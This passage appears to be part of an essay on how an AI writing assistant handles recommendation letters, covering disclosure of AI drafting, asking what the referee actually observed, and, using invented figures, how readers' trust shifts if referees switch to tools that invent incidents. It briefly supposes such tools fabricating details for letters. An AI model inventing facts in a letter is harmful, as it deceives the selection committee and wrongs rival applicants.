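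A better line for Weir's letter would be:

> I drafted this letter with an AI tool from my own notes. The observations and the ranking are mine, the list of his prizes comes from his CV, and I have checked every statement.

She can leave out any part that doesn't apply. In Lena's case, the most useful sentence would be "I know Lena only from my lecture course and its records." It would help the committee judge how much to rely on the letter. It doesn't mention AI, and a referee who wrote the whole letter herself should include it too.

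The letter itself can include much of this information, for example by attributing the prizes to his CV. "I watched him rerun the measurements" also makes clear that she saw it happen, which "he reran the measurements" does not. An assistant can write this way by default if it knows what she saw. The reader then learns who supplied the facts without having to interpret a label, and Weir doesn't risk the disclosure penalty.

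### Officious assistants and careless rivals

Weir may find these questions officious, since she is an experienced professor and asked only for a letter. But a good secretary would also ask what she wanted to say about Tomas, and the questions are not strictly paternalistic, because they mostly protect the committee and the other applicants. They can still be tiresome, so the assistant should ask once, accept her answers without demanding proof that Tomas found the error, and not lecture her on research ethics.

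If the questions annoy her, she can switch to a tool that doesn't ask any. After the Rytr reversal, the FTC seems unlikely to act against such a tool merely because people could misuse it. The damage depends on who switches. In the invented figures, careful assistants raised the reader's confidence from 34% to 53%. If a third of all signers moved to a tool that writes detailed letters for nearly anyone, and they were no different from the rest, confidence would fall to 44%, still a clear improvement on 34%.

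But the referees most likely to leave are those who can't supply an incident. Suppose half of them switch to a tool that always invents one. Then 90% of strong applicants and 65% of weak ones get detailed letters, and the reader's confidence that an applicant with a detailed letter is strong drops to 37%, hardly better than with silent drafting. If all of them switched, every applicant would have a detailed letter and the reader would learn nothing from it.

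A careful assistant therefore has to give these signers something they are willing to send. This is a good reason to include the short letter for Lena in the first reply instead of waiting for Weir to answer the questions. She has a deadline, and using an honest letter already on the screen is less trouble than getting a dishonest one from another website. Some signers will still leave, particularly if they think a short letter makes them look unhelpful.

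Committees could reduce the temptation by telling referees that a short letter is acceptable. If they don't, candidates whose referees use a careful assistant will be at some disadvantage, as candidates with careful referees always have been.

Readers may punish disclosure, which is a reason for the assistant not to press for it. Part of the penalty would fall on Tomas, who had no say in how Weir wrote the letter. If she worked from full notes, checked the result and hasn't been asked about AI, the assistant can leave the matter to her. It should raise disclosure if the recipient has a rule about it, or if the reader would otherwise credit her with knowledge she doesn't have, though in the second case it is usually better to shorten the letter. If she asks it to add that she wrote every word herself, it should decline and tell her why.
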